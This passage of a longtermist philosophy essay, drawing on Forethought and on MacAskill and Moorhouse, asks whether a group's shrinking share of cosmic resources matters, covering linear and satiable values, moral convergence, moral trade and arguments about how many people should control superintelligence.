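The bottom row of the table shows the darkest case, in which the galaxies outside the group's control do more harm than good. A group with 10% of the galaxies can do enough good to outweigh that harm, as long as each of the others' galaxies is less than a ninth as bad as each of the group's is good. With 0.01%, the harm outweighs the good once each of the others' galaxies is more than about a ten-thousandth as bad as each of the group's is good. People who think that no amount of happiness elsewhere makes up for torture would take no comfort even in a favourable total, because they would want the torture stopped and 25 million well-run stars would not stop it.

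MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a future in which people treat digital minds like any other software, as property to use as they wish. If those minds can suffer, the other owners could cause misery on an enormous scale without being sadists, through carelessness or as a by-product of useful work.

This worry also applies to people whose positive hopes are modest. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a view that totals good and bad things separately and counts each only up to a limit. Suppose that a happy civilisation around one star is more than halfway to the limit for good things, and that the same amount of bad would be as far towards the limit for bad things. Then one star system's worth of misery, among the 10<sup>22</sup> stars they assume people could settle, is enough to cancel more than half of the achievable value. The exact figure depends on where the view puts its limits, but someone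 content with a tiny share of the good things could still have reason to care what happens everywhere else.

On Earth, a minority can campaign for a law and expect the police to enforce it. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* explains why this would be harder under "galactic anarchy", in which no government's reach extends across the settled galaxies. A party to a bargain might cheat for millions of years before its partners found out, and word might take even longer to reach everyone else who might deal with it. Governments now fund public goods through compulsory taxes, and it may be impossible to collect these across galaxies. Ord calculates that in about 150 billion years, expansion will have put every cluster of galaxies beyond the reach of every other, making enforcement between them impossible. A disaster in one cluster could then no longer spread to the rest, but no one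 from another cluster could help its victims.

Forethought's title suggests sending a superintelligent watchman with every probe as a remedy. Settlers would have to agree on the watchman's rules before the probes left, because no one could easily catch up with them later. The groups with influence at that point would write the rules, so a group that had let its influence shrink might get no say in even the most basic prohibitions.

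### Is this just envy?

A sceptic could call this complaint ordinary envy. But an envious person would feel better if the other owners' galaxies vanished, whereas by the longtermist's standards that would make the future worse if those owners were doing any good with them.

A harder test is to suppose that the other owners are wiser and would use a galaxy better than the group could, even by the group's own standards. Then *q* is greater than 1, a falling share is a gain, and the group ought to hand over its galaxies. Someone moved only by envy would never reach that conclusion. People who make the longtermist argument may also be envious, and anyone who can't imagine ever handing over a galaxy should wonder which motive is stronger. But their envy would not make any of the five premises false.

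*contra the ai 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* argues that a smaller share could mean a shorter life, a concern separate from envy or influence. Living things and computers use up negentropy, which is roughly the capacity to do useful work, and a thousand galaxies hold about a thousand times as much of it as one. The pleasure of a bigger mansion soon fades, but the number of years a person could live might keep rising almost in proportion to their resources. On this reasoning, the owner of one galaxy would live about a thousandth as long as the owner of a thousand.

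If that is right, people with a small share lose something in their own lives, so even those who care nothing for the far future would have a reason to want more. The critic grants that the owner of a single galaxy would still live for an extremely long time. How much the difference matters depends on whether an extra billion years is worth as much to someone who has already lived many billions of years as to someone who has lived eighty, and many people would say it isn't.

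Premise 1 is a matter for cosmologists, and the next four sections examine the others. The first covers whether value keeps rising with resources, because premise 4 holds in full only for linear values, on which twice the resources are twice as good. The second covers whose values should guide the use of the share. This matters for premise 3, since moral convergence could lead every owner to use a galaxy in much the same way. The third covers moral trade. Premise 5 is weaker if a small holder can use such trade to change what happens in other people's galaxies, although threats could undo the benefit. The last covers premise 2, which assumes that holders will stay in control. That depends on whether today's wealth rankings stay fixed and whether wealth shapes the future at all.

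## Does value keep rising with resources?

A group whose share of resources falls from 10% to 0.01% loses something by its own standards only if it could have done more good with the larger share. It could have done a thousand times more if its values are linear, but perhaps hardly any more if they are satiable, meaning that a limited amount of resources can almost fully meet them.

Let *r* be the number of galaxies that serve a set of values. On linear values, the outcome is worth *r*. On a simple satiable rule, it is worth *r*/(*r* + *h*), where *h* is the number of galaxies needed to get halfway to a ceiling of 1. If *h* is one galaxy, the first galaxy adds 0.5, the second adds 0.17, and no number of galaxies reaches the ceiling. The table shows how much of the best possible outcome each share of the galaxies secures, assuming that the best outcome uses all 20 billion accessible galaxies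 and that galaxies controlled by others have zero value.

| Share | Linear | Satiable, halfway at 1 galaxy | Satiable, halfway at 2 million galaxies | Satiable, halfway at 200 million galaxies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 10% | over 99.9999% | 99.9% | 91.8% |
| 1% | 1% | over 99.9999% | 99.0% | 50.5% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | over 99.9999% | 50.0% | 1.0% |

A small share is not automatically enough for someone with satiable values. Someone who gets half of the maximum possible value from 200 million galaxies loses almost as much as someone with linear values when their share drops to 0.01%. If reaching the halfway point took far more than 20 billion galaxies, value would rise almost in proportion to resources over the whole range that people can reach, and the ceiling would make no practical difference.

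The percentages also describe gambles. MacAskill and Moorhouse define a future as 10% as good as the best one if it is as good as a 10% chance of the best and a 90% chance of extinction. Someone with linear values would therefore give up a guaranteed 0.01% share for anything better than a 0.01% chance of everything. Someone who gets half of the maximum possible value from one galaxy would keep the guaranteed 0.01% even if the alternative were a 99.99% chance of everything.

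### Why a ceiling often doesn't help

In *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay in *Better Futures*, MacAskill and Moorhouse call a moral view "easygoing" if many likely futures come close to the best by its standards, and "fussy" if very few do. Their test case is a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live at any one time, wonderfully happy and free, with war ended and nature restored. Most people would call that nearly ideal. But it fills only one solar system, so on a linear view it is far worse than a gamble with a 0.001% chance of a near-best future and extinction otherwise. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that this looks fanatical, but add that someone could hold a linear view of what is good and still think it wrong to take such gambles.

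On linear views, value depends on how people use resources as well as how many they use. If each parcel of matter contributes to the total independently, some arrangement of matter must produce the most value per unit, and the best future repeats it as often as possible. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect few other arrangements to do even half as well, because the top items in a group often far exceed the rest, as with wealth, city sizes and scientific citations. They quote Bertrand Russell, who said he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of love's joy, and concede that he was probably exaggerating.

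A view that puts a ceiling on value is still linear in practice if the ceiling applies to the universe as a whole, which may be infinite and probably contains a great many alien civilisations. Under the formula above, if nothing else exists, the second good galaxy adds a third as much value as the first. If the universe already holds a thousand good galaxies, the next one adds very little, but the one after it adds 99.8% as much as that, so each new galaxy is worth almost exactly as much as the last.

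A view with a ceiling on value avoids this only if the ceiling applies just to the difference humanity makes. Oddly, someone with such a view can prefer option A to option B even when B gives the universe as a whole at least as good a chance of reaching every level of goodness, and a better chance of reaching some.

It then matters whether people subtract the bad from the good before applying the ceiling or count the two separately. Take a future with 10 units of good and 1 of bad, and another with 5 units of good and no bad, with the halfway point at one unit:

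| | 10 good, 1 bad | 5 good, 0 bad |
|---|---|---|
| Summed together | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Counted separately | 0.41 | 0.83 |

Someone who counts separately cannot make up for misery with more happiness, because happiness is already near its ceiling. This is why a single star system's worth of misery could cancel more than half of the achievable value, as described earlier. A tiny share of resources is enough for this person to produce nearly all the good worth producing, but even a 99.99% share does not guarantee that nobody produces misery in the rest, so they need a say over other people's galaxies.

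Summing is more forgiving, but it produces what MacAskill and Moorhouse call "scale tipping". A million galaxies of misery and exactly enough happy galaxies to balance them sum to zero, the same as extinction. Adding one common-sense utopia around a single star then makes the future more than half as good as the best. It seems absurd that so small a change could do so much. If there is no limit to how bad misery can make a future, the view may also favour human extinction, because a small chance of a terrible future can outweigh a large chance of a near-best one. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that easygoing views are a narrow and rather implausible part of the range of possible views. If so, the belief that a small share of resources can secure most of what is morally valuable depends on that same narrow part.

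### Objections to the model

Some critics object to the toy model in which a future's value is the product of five factors, each between 0 and 1, because no future in that model can be worse than nothing. A future full of suffering animals or mistreated digital minds could be much worse than nothing. More power for humanity, or a larger share for a careless group, might then do harm. MacAskill accepts that such futures are possible and says the essays are mainly about making good futures better.

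The model also treats the five factors as independent, although a society wise enough to get one right may well get the others right too. If all five rose and fell together, the average future would be worth about 17% of the maximum instead of 3%, and about one future in eight would be worth more than half the maximum, instead of one in 1,300.

Another objection concerns the number of factors. With five, perfecting one doubles the average value from about 3% to 6%. With a hundred, the average starts below 10<sup>−30</sup>, so doubling it adds almost nothing. If value were that fragile, a group that kept its 10% share would almost certainly waste its own galaxies too. The worry about a falling share is therefore strongest when value is fragile enough for most owners to waste their galaxies but robust enough for the group to use its own well.

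Scoring futures against the best one can also mislead. In the *better futures discussion thread with fin moorhouse*, Moorhouse warns that a future worth a tiny fraction of the best could be mistaken for a barren or neutral one. Today's world with all the harm and pain removed might score that low, and few people would call it barren.

MacAskill has since proposed a bounded view of a different kind. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), which grew out of MacAskill's work with the philosopher Christian Tarsney, starts from the idea that a future made of endless copies of the single best life would be impoverished. On this view, each experience adds value in a small region of the space of possible experiences, and near-copies add less and less value to the same region. In a toy version with nine kinds of experience, a world of identical lives can score at most 6, while a varied world can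 approach 9.

The ceiling gives people a reason to stop gambling. Suppose someone can repeatedly trade a guaranteed good outcome for a 99.9% chance of ten times as much welfare and a 0.1% chance of nothing. A person with linear values should accept every trade, even though the chance of ending up with anything after 50,000 trades is about 2 in 10<sup>22</sup>. On the Saturation View, the trades stop being worthwhile when extra welfare could only add more of what is already abundant.

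A reader of Forethought's newsletter pointed out that, on this view, once a region is full, people there could lose a great deal without making the world noticeably worse. If the view treats misery the same way as happiness, it could be good to move infinitely many people from bliss to torment so that one person could enjoy an M&M, as long as other people had already saturated those kinds of bliss and torment. Forethought grants that some of the view's implications in very bad worlds are hard to accept. The view also does not settle how large a share is enough, because value rises almost in proportion to resources until near-copies become very common, and nobody knows how many kinds of worthwhile experience there are.

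### Is self-interest always satiable?

The estimate that 25 million stars would give a person nearly all the benefit of owning everything applies to comfort, but people also want other things for themselves. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) gives several examples. Someone might value 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, or want as many blissful copies of themselves as possible. They might collect galaxies for their own sake, or want more shrines to their own image. Someone who wants a grander art installation than a rival's cares about rank, so giving everyone more resources would not help. These wishes are coherent, so self-interest is satiable only for some goods.

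Length of life is the most serious case because almost everybody wants more of it. A critic of AI 2040 argued in July 2026 that lifespan scales with resources. The critic noted that poor people in rich countries now rarely die of famine or plague, but some still die because they lack medicine or housing.

A thousand galaxies would let people live a thousand times longer than one galaxy would only if running out of energy were what ended their lives. If 25 million stars like the Sun each shone for 10 billion years, and a person could store all that energy and use it at today's average rate, it would last about 6 × 10<sup>40</sup> years. If the person had a one-in-a-trillion chance of a fatal accident each year, they would live for about a trillion years on average, and a thousand times more energy would add nothing. Energy would become the limit only if the yearly risk of death fell below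 about one in 10<sup>40</sup>.

To live longer, the owner of a thousand scattered galaxies would also have to move their fuel into one cluster before the expansion of the universe cut the clusters off from one another. Otherwise the galaxies could support a thousand separate copies of the owner, which is a longer life only for someone who counts a copy's years as their own. The owner would then have to use the extra energy for more years of life rather than for a larger mind or more descendants.

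Finally, the later years would have to be worth as much as the earlier ones. Forethought asks whether a person who could live for an extremely long time would choose to relive one perfect experience forever. Most people would prefer variety, even if they were guaranteed never to get bored. If new experiences ran out, the extra years would repeat earlier ones and add less.

Suppose all these conditions do hold. The owner of a thousand galaxies also dies eventually, so the person with one galaxy can only complain about dying sooner. If every year is worth the same, that person misses 99.9% of the life the richer owner gets. But moving one galaxy from the richer owner would double one life and shorten the other by a thousandth, leaving the total number of years unchanged, so the case for moving it would have to rest on fairness. If later years are worth less, moving the galaxy does raise the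 total value of the two lives, but the person with one galaxy was missing much less.

The critic still has a real complaint about fairness, which is that the longer lives would go to whoever happened to be wealthy in the decade when advanced AI arrived. As with Casal's tax, this would be unfair even if nobody were poor, and years of life matter more than money. A strict sufficientarian could answer that somebody with a trillion good years has had enough, but many people who would accept that answer about mansions might hesitate to accept it about life.

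### What billionaires do with their money

As people get richer, they may run out of ordinary wants to spend money on, leaving more for causes. Forethought expresses this with the formula *U* = *f*(*x*) + *y*, where *U* is a person's utility, *x* is what they spend on themselves, *y* is what they spend on others, and each extra dollar of *x* adds less to *f*(*x*) than the one before. Once another dollar spent on themselves would add less to *U* than a dollar given away, they give away the rest. Someone who reached that point at $1 million a year would give away nothing on an income of $1 million and 99.9% of an income of $1 billion.

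Billionaires together own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return. They give away about $50 billion a year, or roughly 6% of that income. Wealth also has very little correlation with the proportion that people give, and within rich countries the correlation may even be negative. Forethought treats this as weak evidence that vastly greater wealth would not make people much more generous.

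The $50 billion is an estimate. The 50 largest US donors gave about $16 billion in 2024, and about a third of the world's billionaires live in the United States. People with more than $30 million gave an estimated $190 billion in 2022. Billionaires hold about a quarter of that group's wealth, which suggests they gave $40 billion to $50 billion if they gave at the same rate as the rest of the group.

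Giving makes up a much larger share of what billionaires spend, perhaps 20–50%, because they reinvest most of their income. That would put their total spending at between $100 billion and $250 billion a year, with at least $550 billion reinvested. They might later give the reinvested money to charity, leave it to their heirs, or use it to build still larger fortunes, and a single year's figures cannot show which.

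The comparison shows that people don't automatically become altruists at a few billion dollars each. It is weaker evidence about people in general, since billionaires are disproportionately people who cared about getting rich, and about owners of millions of stars, whose personal wants might be satisfied at a level of wealth no one has yet reached. It also fits poorly with the guess by Bostrom and colleagues that power has diminishing returns for most people, since many of the very rich keep accumulating long after comfort could explain it, and some of them may want control.

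Forethought concludes more broadly from the theory that if people decide deliberately how to use the cosmos, most of it will serve whichever of their wants are slowest to be satisfied. Those wants could equally be charitable, ideological or selfish. People with satiable values would lose interest in most of the galaxies, leaving those who still wanted more to decide how to use them.

### Acting without knowing which is right

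Nobody can be sure whether value is linear or satiable. A simple way to act under this uncertainty is to score each outcome on each view, from 0 for extinction to 1 for the best feasible future, and average the scores, weighted by how likely each view seems. Suppose someone gives even odds to linear value and to satiable value that reaches half its maximum at one galaxy. A 0.01% share of resources then scores about 0.50, and a 10% share scores about 0.55. Going from nothing to a guaranteed 0.01% therefore matters about ten times as much as going from 0.01% to 10%.

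That method assumes that the stakes are equal on both views, which MacAskill and Moorhouse reject. Around the 1920s, cosmologists began to realise that the affectable universe was over a billion times larger than people had thought. On a linear view, this made saving a life a correspondingly smaller fraction of the value of the best possible future. Anyone using the 0-to-1 scale should therefore have cut the weight they gave to linear values in everyday choices by the same factor, just because of a discovery about the size of the universe.

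MacAskill and Moorhouse find two other methods more plausible. One equalises how widely each view's scores spread across possible outcomes. The other looks for cases where two views seem to agree, for example about how bad suffering is, and builds a common scale from there. Both methods put more at stake on the linear view when every option is better than extinction, but they can still favour different options. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare a safe option, with a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, with an ambitious one that has a 70% chance of a near-best future and a 10% chance of dystopia. The 0-to-1 method strongly favours the safe option, equalising the spread slightly favours it, and the common scale strongly favours the ambitious one.

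Putting linear and satiable values on a common scale can let linear values outweigh everything else. Suppose the two views agree about the value of the first small improvement to an empty galaxy. All 20 billion galaxies are then worth 20 billion on the linear view and less than 1 on the satiable view. Someone who gave the linear view a one-in-a-billion chance of being right would still expect 20 times as much value from it as the satiable view allows at most. They should therefore treat a falling share as a disaster, even though they are almost certain that it isn't one.

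Many people would take that as a reason to distrust the method. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention another way to resist it. Before learning what the universe was like, someone with unbounded values would most want influence in worlds where they could create far more value than is possible here, perhaps an infinite amount. On that reasoning, unbounded values should have very little influence in this world. Linear values could also behave like satiable ones in practice. For example, a utilitarian might try to maximise the chance of creating infinite value. If they tried the most promising routes first, each extra galaxy would add less to that chance.

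The choice of scale matters less for dividing up the galaxies than for deciding whether to gamble. On the 0-to-1 scale, a person who gave the two views even odds would do best to set aside about 141,000 galaxies for the satiable one, or 0.0007% of the total. On the common scale, someone who was 99% sure of the satiable view would set aside about nine galaxies, enough to satisfy it about 90% of the way. In both cases, linear values would get nearly all the galaxies, and satiable values would still be mostly satisfied. The same arithmetic makes Shulman and Bostrom's compromise between humans and digital minds attractive, and people with different values might reach a similar division by bargaining. Forethought argues that people should aim to give easily satisfied views a small fraction of all resources, because this would leave nearly everything for other views.

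If the odds are even, the common scale gives the satiable view nothing, because every galaxy does at least as much good on the linear view. Anyone who wants to protect a small share for the satiable view must then either reject the scale or treat the share as a right that such calculations can't override. Setting aside nine galaxies would be a small sacrifice, since by Ord's estimate delaying expansion into space by three years would lose about as many.

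## Whose values should hold the share?

A person with linear values wants as many galaxies as possible put to good use, but it makes no difference to her who owns them if the other owners would use them as she would. She needs a further reason for wanting her own values to keep a hold on the future. People give four:

- My values are right.
- They are mine, or my community's.
- Anyone can be wrong about morality, so many holders are safer than a few.
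- Everyone has a right to a say.

These reasons support different ways of dividing the future. Someone who is sure of being right wants as large a share as possible for one view, while someone who worries about moral error wants many people to hold shares, without needing one themselves. How much weight each reason deserves depends partly on whether people would eventually agree about values.

### If everyone came to agree

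Moral convergence happens when people reflect and come to hold the same moral view and act on it. Suppose some of the other owners converge on a group's view and use their galaxies exactly as the group would, while the rest waste theirs. The table shows how good the future is by the group's standards if every galaxy counts equally.

| Other owners who converge | Group holds 10% | Group holds 0.01% |
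|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 100% |
| Half | 55% | 50% |
| 1% | 10.9% | 1.0% |
| None | 10% | 0.01% |

When its share falls a thousand-fold, the group loses about a tenth of the value if half the others converge, and nine tenths if only 1% do.

MacAskill and Moorhouse examine the prospects for convergence in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*. They argue that people must not only agree on what is best but also want to do it, whatever it turns out to be. Someone who fights poverty because they believe nothing is more important may carry on after learning that something else is. That person will not follow an argument to a surprising conclusion. A surprising number of readers of early drafts thought that powerful people would, in which case even a global dictator might work out what makes a future valuable and bring it about.

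Nearly everyone values health, wealth and freedom, and this agreement is one ground for hope. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that these goods help with almost any aim, so people can agree on them while disagreeing about the aims. Today a person who thinks only pleasure matters and a person who thinks only satisfied desires matter both want better hospitals. With enough technology, the first might build beings that feel uniform bliss and have hardly any desires, and the second would see little value in them.

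Some of the agreement also comes from pressure to conform. The Mormon Church treated polygamy as a religious duty until the US government pressed it to stop. In 1890 its president announced a revelation against the practice, and most Mormons now disapprove of it.

People have also done very little moral reflection so far, so their views may be close now even if further reflection would drive them far apart. If views change at random as people reflect, the typical distance between them grows with the square root of the time spent reflecting, so reflecting 10,000 times as long would leave them about 100 times as far apart.

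Moral progress, such as the abolition of slavery, is weaker evidence than it seems that values improve over time. People who grew up with modern values will naturally judge that history has been moving towards the right ones. Much of the progress also happened because the victims could organise, protest and persuade. Chickens cannot do this, and people slaughter about 200 million of them a day. Digital minds might not protest either, because engineers could design them never to complain.

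Superintelligent advisers might do better, since they could correct factual mistakes and bad reasoning. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI will probably come to reason about ethics better than any human. But people choose their advisers, and politicians usually choose ones who share their outlook. Many people would also refuse to act on what they learned. For example, most people would still buy their partner a birthday present even if they suspected that, after long reflection, they would see no special reason to favour their partner over a stranger.

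### With moral facts and without them

Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks. If they are right, careful reasoners have a truth to converge on, and MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that this makes convergence more likely. But they worry that the truth might seem weird or even alien to most people, and that learning it might then not motivate them.

How much the true moral view would move people depends on whether moral beliefs motivate them. Internalists hold that anyone who really believes an act is wrong has some motive to avoid it. If so, people who like their lives as they are have a motive not to learn the true view, as someone might avoid a lecture about giving to charity. Externalists hold that a person can believe an act is wrong and be no less inclined to do it. Everybody could then accept the true view and carry on as before, like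 the many people who agree that they ought to give more and don't.

Anti-realists deny that there are moral truths of this kind. On the simplest version of subjectivism, one outcome is better than another, for me, if I prefer it. People prefer different things, starting with their own survival over other people's. On a more careful version, one outcome is better, for me, if I would prefer it after an ideal process of reflection. But if no process is objectively correct, each person will use the one they like, and there is little reason to expect their preferences to converge.

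MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this with two people who have both become classical utilitarians and so believe that the best future contains the most happiness. They still have to agree on what happiness is, which physical structures produce it most efficiently, and which experiences are best out of a vast range, including many that nobody has ever had. If most experiences are less than half as good as the best ones, each could regard the other's ideal galaxy as mostly wasted.

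One reply is that everybody is drawn to some mental states and repelled by others, which gives reflection a common target. But people also value things that repel them, such as hard exercise and sad films. Another reply is that, after reflection, people may want others' wishes to be fulfilled. MacAskill and Moorhouse answer in a Forethought footnote that such reflection will leave people extraordinarily different from who they were when they began. They compare the hope that people will want this to a six-year-old's certainty that a classmate will be a best friend for life.

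Both halves of the case have weaknesses. Nobody knows that the moral truth, if there is one, is alien to us, and it could be quite close to common sense. The argument from anti-realism matters mainly to people who would consider few possible futures close to ideal. Two people with easily satisfied values could disagree about many details and still find each other's galaxies nearly ideal.

### What forty years of surveys show

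As societies grow richer and have more contact with each other, their values might converge even without deep reflection. Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, tested this idea with data from the World Values Survey, which has questioned people in many countries since 1981. They used 40 questions that appeared in every round, answered by 406,185 people in the 76 countries that had taken part more than once by 2022. For each question, they measured how widely the countries' average answers were spread.

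The spread grew on 27 of the 40 questions. It grew by 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable, 94% on prostitution, 61% on euthanasia and 42% on whether children should learn obedience. When first surveyed, 39% of Australians and 32% of Pakistanis listed obedience among the important qualities in a child. In the latest round, 18% of Australians and 49% of Pakistanis did.

Rising wealth did not make countries' values more alike. Income per person in both Hong Kong and Canada rose from about $25,000 in 2000 to about $50,000 in 2020. Both became more tolerant of homosexuality, but Canada changed faster, and the gap between them widened by half. Jackson and Medvedev suggest that rising wealth may have driven the divergence by making Western countries more permissive without having the same effect in most others. Neighbouring countries, however, became more alike in their values.

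The divergence has slowed. In the 33 countries with data from the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s, values were further apart in the 2000s than in the 1990s, but the gap did not change significantly after that. Jackson and Medvedev warn that the study's 40 questions do not cover every value, and that other periods might look different. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite the study but note that they had not vetted it.

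A survey records what people tell an interviewer, so it cannot show what they would believe after a thousand years of thought. But the results do count against the simpler hope that wealth and contact alone will produce agreement. If AI makes every country rich, people who want others to adopt their values should not expect growth alone to bring that about.

### Values that are right, and values that are ours

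A person whose values are right needs a share only if other people won't discover the same values and act on them, and in that case she needs it badly. But everyone who is mistaken and equally confident will also conclude that they need a share. If a thousand groups hold incompatible views with equal conviction, at most one of them is right, so conviction alone gives each group no better than one chance in a thousand of being right.

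She may have better evidence than her own conviction, such as arguments that have survived years of criticism. But she can show those arguments to other people, and the stronger they are, the less she needs power to get her views adopted. So being right is mainly a good reason to want a share when others cannot follow the arguments, or follow them and don't care.

People who want a share because the values are theirs can ignore all this. A community may want its language and festivals to survive without believing that they are better than anyone else's. Outsiders don't have to share that wish, but they may respect it because they want the same protection for themselves. Limited resources can fully satisfy most wishes of this kind. A people that wants to live by its own customs needs a secure home and enough members, and a single star system might be enough. A guarantee of keeping that home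 then matters far more than the size of the share. This doesn't hold for communities whose values apply to everybody, such as believers who want every soul to be saved.

It is also unclear how long a person's values would stay the same. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask readers to imagine explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest of 2500 BCE. If millennia of reflection would change someone that much, a galaxy held for their future self might be used to promote values they would now find foreign. They could prevent this by permanently locking in their present values, but then they could never correct a mistake in them.

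### Why the number of holders matters

To quantify the worry about moral error, suppose one person in 10,000 holds the right view and *n* rulers are chosen at random. The probability that at least one of them holds that view is 1 − 0.9999<sup>*n*</sup>.

| Number of rulers | Chance that at least one holds the right view | Average share of power behind the right view |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 0.01% |
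| 1,000 | 9.5% | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 0.01% |
| 100,000 | 99.995% | 0.01% |

The right view's average share of power, in the last column, is the same however many rulers there are. With 100 rulers, the right view usually has no power, and about one time in a hundred it has 1%. With 100,000, it almost always has about 0.01%. Spreading power out therefore makes the future better on average only if a little influence for the right view does much more good than none, and further influence adds less.

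This is true if the right view is satiable. Suppose it reaches half its maximum value at 2 million galaxies (0.01% of the total), and that galaxies controlled by rulers with other views are worth nothing. With 100,000 rulers, the future achieves on average about 49% of the maximum value, and with 100 rulers about 1%. If the right view is linear, both average 0.01%. Moral trade, in which people with different views bargain so that each gets more of what they value, could make small shares valuable even on a linear view.

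Spreading power also makes it more likely that some of it goes to the worst people. If one person in 10,000 would fill galaxies with suffering, a group of 100,000 rulers will include about ten such people, while a group of 100 has a 99% chance of including none. Someone who thinks no amount of good makes up for misery could reasonably prefer the smaller group, unless the larger one had rules to restrain its members.

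In practice, the rulers would not be chosen at random. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* describes several ways AI could narrow the range of values among the powerful. A small group might seize power in a coup, automation might shift wealth to people who own capital, or one country might come to dominate the rest. A thousand rulers from one company's senior staff might have no more varied values than a few dozen people chosen at random.

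*The value of moral diversity* estimates that the best number of power-holders is between 10,000 and a million, if they differ from one another as much as randomly chosen people do. More diversity allows more moral trade and probably better reflection, but it also brings conflict and failures to cooperate. For example, 10,000 owners might all care a little about preserving some natural wonder in space, but each might leave the others to pay for it. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* calls this free-rider problem surprisingly hard to escape.

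A million people holding power would still be only about one in every 8,000 people now alive. So the worry about error is a good argument against rule by a handful of people, but it gives most people no reason to expect a share.

### Would fewer controllers be safer?

Some people who write about AI safety would rather have very few people control superintelligence. Their main fear is that an AI that obeys its owner could help that owner invent new weapons or build a still stronger AI. If each owner had a one-in-ten-million chance of attempting something catastrophic in a given year, 8 billion owners would make about 800 attempts a year, while a hundred owners would make one every 100,000 years on average. Defenders would have to stop every attempt, and the surveillance they would need could also put power into very few hands.

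The same writers add that a secure ruler might behave better than past rulers did. Owners of serfs and plantations were cruel largely because cruelty was profitable, and kings were often brutal because losing the throne could mean death. A ruler with a loyal superintelligence would have nothing to fear, would not need anyone's labour, and could make everyone rich at almost no cost.

Critics read the history differently. King Leopold II of Belgium ruled the Belgians fairly mildly while his agents in the Congo worked people to death, and the Belgians had far more power to resist him. People whose labour isn't needed may also be treated badly, as Native Americans were by settlers who wanted only their land. A ruler could ask for an AI that flatters, and a life without danger or challenge may leave a person complacent instead of wise. Critics also argue that technology that helps attackers helps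 defenders too.

Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* gives a different argument for a single decision-maker. Suppose that each of the five factors in MacAskill and Moorhouse's toy model depends on one decision, which is either right or wrong. If five people make one decision each, with a 20% chance of being right, all five are right one time in 3,125. One person who gets everything right 10% of the time and everything wrong otherwise is less reliable on each decision, but produces a great future one time in ten. The argument assumes that good judgement in one area goes with good judgement in the others. Like the model, it also assumes that bad outcomes have no value, rather than negative value.

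People on both sides of this debate sometimes confuse access to dangerous capabilities with influence over what the future is for. A few people could have the access while many share the influence, much as a few officers control a democracy's nuclear weapons but do not write its laws. *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* takes roughly this position. It assumes that humanity will survive the arrival of advanced AI only if a small group takes drastic action, but it argues that this group must not lock in its own moral opinions, or those of any company or country. Critics doubt that a group with that much power would leave the larger questions to everyone else.

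### A say for everyone

People may have a right to a say in the future even if they would use it badly. Being right does not give someone authority over others. People who doubt someone's expertise have no reason of their own to obey, and moral experts are especially hard to identify. This reason for giving people a say holds whether or not their values would converge. A woman who would agree with her rulers after a century of thought can still object that they never asked her.

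She could have this complaint however rich she was, like Axelsen and Nielsen's citizens who had one vote each while others had two. But on this ground she can claim only an equal vote, which is already tiny among 8 billion people and would become far smaller if digital minds could vote too.

Voting can also deprive minorities of things they could have kept with their own share of resources. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a majority may ban something it has little use for but a minority treasures. They give the example of psychedelic drugs, which most rich countries outlaw even though some people value them highly and they arguably do little social harm. If everyone voted on how to use every galaxy, a group with 1% of the population might control none of them, whereas dividing the galaxies equally among people would give that group 1%.

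Later generations have a claim too. In a letter to James Madison, Thomas Jefferson argued that every constitution naturally expires after 19 years, because the earth belongs to the living. Forethought similarly proposes that major new laws and institutions, especially those concerning AI rights and resources in space, should lapse unless people renew them.

### Does this justify seeking power?

If good futures are rare and other people will not converge on your values, it may seem that you should gather as much power as you can. MacAskill and Moorhouse resist this by separating three scenarios:

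- **No convergence.** Even in good conditions, beings with different preferences almost never converge.
- **Human convergence.** Humans generally converge with one another, but aliens and AIs generally do not converge with them.
- **Broad convergence.** A fairly high proportion of humans, aliens and AIs would all converge.

Human convergence is a popular view, but they find it the hardest to believe. What humans have in common is too vague to lead them all to the same narrow set of values. Something outside human nature would have to lead them there, such as the strength of the arguments or how good certain experiences feel, and that would probably lead aliens and AIs there too.

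Only the no-convergence scenario favours seeking power, and MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate how much a person could gain in it. Suppose you hold a billionth of all power, and the future is on course to be worth a hundred-millionth of what it would be if you held all power. The second figure is larger because you might influence important decisions or gain from moral trade. If a lifetime of successful effort multiplied your power by a hundred, it would raise the future's value by about a millionth of that maximum.

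MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this with ordinary useful work under broad convergence. Suppose a surviving future would be 10% as good as the best one. Raising the chance of survival by one in 100,000 then adds 0.00001 × 0.1, or one millionth of the value of the best future. They think a person who devotes a career to the problem can do better than that, so they conclude that people should mostly act as if broad convergence were true. MacAskill also cares more about what happens in that scenario, though he and Moorhouse call this a much more debatable reason.

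The estimate for ordinary work is a guess, and it can hold for at most 20,000 people, because if each of them lowered the risk by one in 100,000, together they would remove the full 20%. The comparison also leaves out how likely each scenario is. Someone who thought no convergence was a hundred times as likely as broad convergence would need to raise the chance of survival by more than one in 1,000 for the useful work to be the better choice.

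The comparison fails altogether for the powerful, as Forethought concedes in a footnote. Suppose a state holds 1% of the world's power and could reach 10%. Even without any bonus from trade, this would make the future nine percentage points better by the state's own standards. To do as much good under broad convergence by making survival likelier, the state would have to raise the chance of survival by 90 percentage points, but that chance can rise by only 20. Alternatively, it would have to raise the quality of the surviving future from 10% to about 21% of the best. A large firm that went from 0.01% of the world's power to 1% would gain about one percentage point, which is still 10,000 times the gain of MacAskill and Moorhouse's individual.

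States and firms can do more useful work than one person. They also contain people with many different values, so a gain for "the state's values" may really be a gain for whoever runs it. Rivals would also respond, so the gain might never come. Still, the calculation mostly gives a reason for restraint to people who had little chance of taking power anyway, so other arguments are needed to restrain governments and large companies.

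### Enlarging the total before dividing it

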